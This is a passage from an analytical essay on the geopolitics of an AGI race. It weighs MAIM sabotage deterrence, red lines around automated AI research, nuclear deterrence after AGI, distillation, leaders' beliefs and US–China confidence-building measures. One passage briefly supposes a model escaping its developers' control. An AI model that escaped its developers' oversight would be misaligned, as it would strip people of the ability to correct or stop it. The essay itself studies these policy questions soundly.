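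Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to rely on espionage to monitor each other until inspections begin. That breaks the circle only if espionage is good enough at the start, which Arnold disputes. The spies could also steal the technology they were monitoring, so a government may not tolerate them for the sake of stability. Hendrycks and Khoja show that MAIM did not create the difficulty of observing rivals' AI projects, but a policy of attacking on the basis of spies' reports makes errors in those reports more dangerous.

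### The red line

Hendrycks has given "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example of a red line. Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, the deterring state must be able to monitor the line, and both states must understand where it is.

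Abecassis thinks a recursion fails as a red line because it comes so late that a state may have almost no time to respond. An earlier line would be hard to draw, because a model built to be good at programming will also be good at AI research, and developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will do. They can also improve a model considerably after training it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, warn of "salami slicing", in which a state advances by steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

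Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is still more careful than it would be if NATO countries never fired.

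Vague threats can deter, but in both examples the forbidden act is an event that everyone would notice, such as a blackout or an aircraft crossing a border. The automation of AI research has so far been gradual. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. In February the share had been under 1 per cent. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work.

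A Chinese official with these figures would not know when to act. Claude would lead all of the work in early 2028 if its share kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, but by mid-November 2026 if the share kept multiplying at the same rate. Even 100 per cent might not be a recursion, because Hendrycks and Khoja define one as fully autonomous and people might still be supervising. A rival would have to judge from abroad whether the supervisors were making real decisions or approving whatever Claude proposed.

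Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). An official who tracked the speed of research might therefore see no emergency, even though the share of work led by Claude had risen sharply in six months.

If China attacked at 26 per cent, it would be attacking a private company for doing supervised research, and most governments would call it the aggressor, but waiting for proof of full autonomy might leave it too late to act. Sabotage might be both justifiable and useful somewhere between these points, but neither government could be sure where, and they would probably choose different points. China also knows these numbers only because Anthropic published them, and companies would have a good reason to stop publishing any number that could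 trigger an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja therefore answer the demand for an exact line, but not the complaint that a recursion may have no visible beginning. Inspectors could help by checking, for example, whether people must approve each new model before training starts. Some developers may support this. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic favours a verifiable option to slow or pause frontier development.

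### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised MAIM soon after it appeared, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The critics argue that the threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They add that the threat might speed up the race, since a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the attack.

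They also argued that a state which gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, it may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, a sabotaged project costs it 5 in wasted spending, and it loses nothing by stopping. Racing is then worthwhile unless sabotage has a better than 95 per cent chance of success. If the rival adds a punishment that sets the state back another 100, a 49 per cent chance is enough to deter it.

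Sabotage is unlikely to be anywhere near 95 per cent reliable. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed them but never stopped them. The sample of games is small, but the results fit the expectation that a determined state would repair the damage and continue. To deter such a state, a rival would have to threaten more than the state's AI projects, which would increase the danger of war.

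Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a project. Small interventions would warn the other side, and a threat aimed at recursion would push it towards less risky methods. A state that hardened its data centres would have less money for research, and it would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. They also doubt that any government would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences once it expected rivals to respond this way. This is a reasonable defence of a more modest MAIM, which slows the race but offers much less assurance of stopping a project.

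Another objection, from Wildeford and Delaney, is that the victim could deter the saboteur. They cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, and suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. This is weaker than their previous answer, because a saboteur still has to fear retaliation. Their own example of the power grid supports the critics. If a vague American threat has kept rivals from attacking the grid, it could also keep them from attacking data centres.

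Wildeford and Delaney add that governments regard training an AI model as normal business but would regard a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the danger, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But governments accepted MAD after seeing what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they may have to decide about superintelligence without any such demonstration.

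Delaney later estimated the chance that MAIM would work, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The estimate starts with a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, there is a 60 per cent chance that its attacks will delay American development by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of working. The inputs are one analyst's judgements, but they show that a person can think each step of the argument more likely than not and still expect MAIM to fail.

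### Escalation, and how long deterrence could last

The escalation ladder is supposed to keep a conflict small by letting states begin with mild measures. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that cyberattacks and covert sabotage will stop working, because governments will guard important AI projects better and AI systems may find and fix security flaws faster than attackers can use them. A state that wanted to enforce MAIM would then have only missiles left. It might fire on a data centre in the mistaken belief that its rival was training a dangerous system there. The danger is greater because MAIM works only if everyone understands it, and in a crisis some official may not.

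Hendrycks and Khoja do not address Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum by name, but they respond in general to fears of escalation. They argue that a race for superintelligence would invite attacks anyway, and that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might choose outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's best models. They also argue that an escalation ladder both sides understand is safer than improvised attacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that racing also raises the risk of nuclear war, but they cannot say which course is more dangerous and do not rule out deterrence.

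The answer is convincing as long as the lower rungs work, so it depends heavily on the agreement not to fortify. Each state would have to leave its most valuable projects exposed to a rival it distrusts, and trust that rival to do the same. A state that broke the agreement could claim, perhaps truthfully, that it was protecting itself from thieves.

Even if both states kept to the agreement, sabotage would become less effective over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers train powerful systems without huge data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument only requires MAIM to hold for some years, until states can verify each other's conduct. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff would end with several states supervising a slow, cautious recursion and sharing its benefits.

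The states would therefore have to agree on verification while sabotage was still a serious threat. If the talks dragged on, a government that saw its power to disrupt its rival fading would have a reason to use that power before it was gone. Moltke argued for war in 1914 on the same grounds.

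## Whether being first to AGI would be decisive, and what follows if leaders believe it

Americans who want to win the race and the designers of MAIM agree that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others. If they are wrong, a government has much less reason to rush towards AGI or to attack a rival that is ahead. The political scientists James Fearon and Alex Weisiger think the first state would gain less than either group supposes.

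### Nuclear weapons after AGI

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon argues that even massive economic growth from AGI would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. A state once had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but a nuclear-armed state can destroy them even while it is losing on the battlefield. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States, despite its wealth and military power, has not persuaded North Korea to give them up.

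He compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

To escape nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed all its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them against the real target. As an invented example, if a strike depended on 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of success. AGI might improve those odds, but Fearon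 doubts that it could estimate them reliably.

A worried defender could also make the task harder. It could add decoys, move missile submarines into large lakes or hide bombs inside the attacker's country. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks and check orders against printed codes. Many of these measures do not require AGI.

Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence would be harder still. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that could not get its missiles through might smuggle in small bombs the way traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

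Fearon argues that if AGI made one side's first strike somewhat more likely to work, the other side would build new weapons and change how it deployed its forces, which could bring new risks. In an intense crisis, each side might also fear that the other was about to strike. But he thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely, and he worries more about AGI helping terrorists make biological weapons.

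Fearon's one large exception is a superintelligence that could control the minds of generals and leaders, which might defeat all these precautions. He sees little use in planning for such powers, because whatever the defence, someone can imagine a capability that beats it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall and two co-authors reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

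This is a fair warning against treating Fearon's list of countermeasures as complete. But the uncertainty should also deter an attacker, who would need to be almost sure of success because a single surviving submarine could destroy several cities. The loser of the race could be much less certain that an attack would succeed and still fear one, so Fearon's good reasons for the winner not to strike don't guarantee that the loser will stay calm.

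### Battlefields and computer networks

Nuclear weapons do not protect everything a state cares about. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, considers how much AGI would help in conventional war, both by making better decisions and by making faster ones.

Making better decisions gives a limited advantage because an opponent can be unpredictable. In Fearon's example, a general could choose where to attack by tossing a coin in private, and no enemy could foresee the choice until the order went out. Weisiger points to Germany's defeat of France in 1940, which depended on deception and great risk. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off the German army. An AGI might find the best available gamble, but that gamble could still fail. Early military AGI might also have blind spots that an enemy could learn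 to exploit.

Speed could matter more, for example if AGI directed swarms of drones faster than people could respond. But in Ukraine each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and even simple netting. Weisiger expects an army using AGI to lose equipment quickly too, so the rate at which its factories replaced those losses would limit its advance. Many of the benefits of speed should also arrive before AGI does.

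Fearon suspects that once several states have AGI, better sensors and targeting will favour defenders, because attackers still have to cross ground and expose themselves. Foch left that exposure out of his arithmetic before 1914. Fearon is less confident about the period when only one state has AGI. China might use it to improve its missile targeting and disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A state that could shut down its rival's military communications while keeping its own secure would also have a large advantage, at least briefly.

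Weisiger accepts that AGI is most likely to outperform people in cyber operations, but notes that Russia has had every reason to disable Ukrainian society with cyberattacks and has not managed it. Russia's failure may be a poor guide to the future. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that a shortage of human experts has been the main limit on cyber operations, and that AI will ease that shortage. More capable attackers still could not easily reach systems not connected to outside networks, so nuclear forces should be safer than power grids or ports.

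Winning battles would not guarantee control of the defeated country either. Weisiger notes that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq, but not because it lacked military strength. AGI would not necessarily make an occupied population easier to govern, and people might resist more stubbornly if they thought every message they saw was machine-made propaganda.

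These arguments are weaker if AGI speeds up all military research at once. Rendall and his co-authors quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely". They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

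In Ukraine, both sides can counter each other's new weapons because they innovate at roughly similar speeds. A country doing ten times as much research as its enemy might introduce new weapons faster than the enemy could adapt. But it would still have to build the weapons and train people or robots to use them. Fearon thinks the largest military gains may go to whichever country uses AGI to make its defence industry radically more efficient. He doubts that intelligence alone would be enough to achieve this, because governments and companies would also have to settle conflicts over money and control.

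The sceptics' case is strongest on nuclear weapons, because old and fairly cheap countermeasures could work against very advanced technology. It is weaker on a conventional war over Taiwan, where a temporary lead could be enough to win.

### How long a lead would last

A small lead in AI could compound into a large one, as Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint*, but the follower can also learn from the leader. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies do the pioneering work, collecting the results through espionage and trying to put the technology to better use. A government with this plan would have little reason to attack American laboratories, because that would destroy research it hoped to copy.

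Distillation is an easier way to catch up than stealing a model. A developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, without seeing the stronger model's weights. In January 2025, OpenAI said that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't easily measure how much distillation helps, because a company that distils a rival's model may also have good researchers and ideas of its own.

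A company can block distillation by keeping its best model to itself. It would earn less from the model but could still use it for research. Distillation may therefore narrow the gap between products on sale without narrowing the gap between secret models. If American laboratories began an intelligence recursion in secret, China would have to rely on theft or its own research to keep up, and Chinese officials would have less evidence of how far behind they were.

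The country with the best model also won't necessarily have the strongest army. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States builds AGI a year before China but takes five years to spread it through its armed forces, while China takes three. China would finish a year before the United States. If both countries took five years, the United States would still finish a year ahead, so slow adoption helps the follower only if it adopts faster than the leader or uses the extra time to prepare countermeasures.

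Michael Mazarr gives another reason to doubt that victory would be sudden and complete. He predicts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that superintelligence will come through many small steps and reach some fields long before others. A country might lead in writing software while gaining little in biology, where experiments and complex causes slow progress. If so, neither government would face a single moment when it had to act or lose everything.

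### What leaders believe

A government acts on its own estimate of the lead, which may be badly wrong. Mueller argues that decision-makers' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how fast it is actually coming or what it will do. For war to follow, leaders must first feel threatened enough to consider force, and then decide that attacking is better than holding back. He cites Japan's leaders in 1941 as an example of choosing a disastrous war out of desperation, and can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly if they expected to lose the race decisively.

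Under the formula for when a state does better to attack, leaders can have reason to attack without being certain that a rival's AGI would be decisive. Consider a state with a 0.6 chance of winning a war now, a cost of war of 0.3 and a weight of 0.9 on the future. Attacking is worth 0.3. Waiting is worth 0.325 if the rival's AGI would lower the state's chance of winning only to 0.55, but 0.1 if it would lower it to 0.1. The state does better to attack once its leaders put the chance of the larger shift above 11 per cent. If the cost of war were 0.6, as in the earlier table, the state would still do better to wait.

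Exaggerated hopes can start a race in the same way. RAND's prisoner's dilemma model depends on the benefits governments perceive. In the earlier example, both countries could hold back when the winner's prize was 10 and the shared harm was 3. If their leaders think the prize is 18, the gain from accelerating alone rises from 2 to 4 and both accelerate.

Mueller therefore advises a country that is ahead not to oversell AGI's military potential while its rival is insecure. He admits that the American government has little influence over such claims, because AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims that attract investment. Weisiger likewise thinks military AI will be destabilising only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Mueller, argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, and that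 a faster and more transparent race might shorten it. Greater transparency would require rivals to be open when they most wanted to keep secrets.

The evidence from Washington is mixed. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Yet his administration has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats as a sign that the United States is not consistently racing. Mazarr's essay describes American officials and AI executives as confident that they are ahead and can stay there. People who believe this have little reason to attack, though they might lose that confidence after a Chinese breakthrough.

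Beijing does not appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. Rendall and his co-authors see less secrecy and control over technology than in the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not expect a sudden strategic defeat and think spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

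China is still competing. Lonergan (2026) reports in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that its latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Chinese military researchers have also treated Google DeepMind's AI work as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. Beijing might therefore regard what Americans consider private business as a government project. If American leaders act as though a race has begun, China may feel compelled to join it. Even a false belief can create this pressure, as in 1914, when Russia had to prepare for a German offensive whether or not the theory behind it was right.

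In RAND's *Two Moonshots* exercises, Predd and colleagues had participants work through an imagined emergency with someone playing the president's national security adviser. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage gave more aggressive advice, as we would expect if Mueller is right. But players did not have to live with the consequences of their advice, and those already inclined to be aggressive may have been more likely to believe in the advantage.

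### Shrinking the window without threatening sabotage

A government could try to make an attack less tempting or a rival's lead less frightening. Mazarr's colleagues Frelinger and Mueller focus on the first aim in their AGI Rideout strategy. They want the United States to protect its AI industry and develop defences against whatever AI-enabled forces an adversary builds. The strategy does not require the United States to win the race or slow it down, so it could be useful whether AGI came quickly or gradually.

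The main weakness of making an AGI project harder to attack is cost. Mueller's own chapter on deterring attacks points out that a country has to pay for most defences in advance, and that an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Duplicate data centres and strict security also slow research, so the companies that own the data centres may resist these measures, especially if they think being first is very valuable. A Chinese leader who fears American superintelligence would not be reassured to learn that the American project had become harder to attack.

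Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China would offer reassurance by formally promising not to attack each other's AI projects, rather than threatening to do so as under MAIM. Each would also gather better intelligence, keep up in AI development and make its society more resilient to cyberattacks, engineered diseases and other harm from AI. Neither would then need to fear that one missed breakthrough would leave it helpless.

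The plan depends on progress being gradual and uneven. Mazarr acknowledges that a single profound threshold could change leaders' calculations. An intelligence recursion would give both governments a reason to break a promise not to attack. They would also find it difficult to stay level if each wanted a small lead for safety.

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that, if it gained a decisive advantage, it would not use it to threaten their survival. Spending money to show good intentions would not work, because an aggressive government would spend as much to avoid being attacked before it was ready. Public promises are little better, because a state that no longer needed other countries could break its word with little consequence, and a new president might not share the intentions of the one who made the promise.

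They think an escrow arrangement is more promising. The United States would hand over valuable assets and get them back only if it kept its promise. But AGI might make the country so rich that losing those assets would no longer matter. Another possibility is to build AI systems that refuse to help threaten another country's survival. Developers do not yet know how to make such refusals reliable, and China would have to verify that the United States had no secret system that lacked this safeguard.

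Verification is therefore the main weakness of this approach, but imperfect reassurance could still help. Suppose that a restrained rival would later leave half the stakes to the state for which attacking was worth 0.3. If that state's leaders are certain that the rival's AGI will be decisive, waiting is better only if they see at least a 44 per cent chance of restraint. If they think there is only a 20 per cent chance that AGI will be decisive, a 22 per cent chance of restraint is enough. Patell and Guest make the same point without these numbers, arguing that the less certain a rival is that it faces domination, the less the United States has to prove.

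When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan classes these steps as confidence-building measures, voluntary arrangements that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental escalation. The steps include no enforcement or verification and leave the balance of AI power unchanged.

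A channel could help if a model escaped its developers' control, or if a false intelligence report like the one about the Chinese ship appeared during a crisis. It would do less for a government that feared where its rival would be in three years. In mid-November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

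Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier AI talks between the United States and China turned into exchanges of grievances or broke down over unrelated disputes. To avoid this, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends regular meetings with a narrow agenda, drawing on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. Such meetings could continue without much trust, but they would have to leave out what either country would do with a decisive lead.
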